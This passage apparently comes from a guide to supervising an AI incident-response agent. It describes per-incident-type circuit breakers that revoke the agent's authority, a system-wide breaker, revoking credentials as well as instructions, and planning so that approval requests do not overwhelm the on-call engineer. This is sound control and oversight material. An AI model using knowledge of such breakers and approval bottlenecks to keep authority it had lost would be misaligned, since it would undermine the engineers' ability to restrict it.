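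The circuit breakers in Malik's system can withdraw authority for one type of incident at a time, which suits an agent whose level varies by action. If the shop's agent starts making bad restarts, it can lose permission to restart servers on its own but still roll back tested feature flags. Failures across all incident types suggest a shared cause, such as the model, and warrant using the system-wide breaker.

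Lowering an agent's level has to change its credentials as well as its instructions. The shop should also test the lower level before it needs it. If a controller has handled 40 restarts a night and now requires approval for each one, the engineer on call will get 40 requests. She may approve them without reading, or checkout may stay slow while the requests wait. The shop can avoid this by scheduling a second engineer for the first nights or letting older, rule-based automation handle the restarts until the agent passes its tests again.
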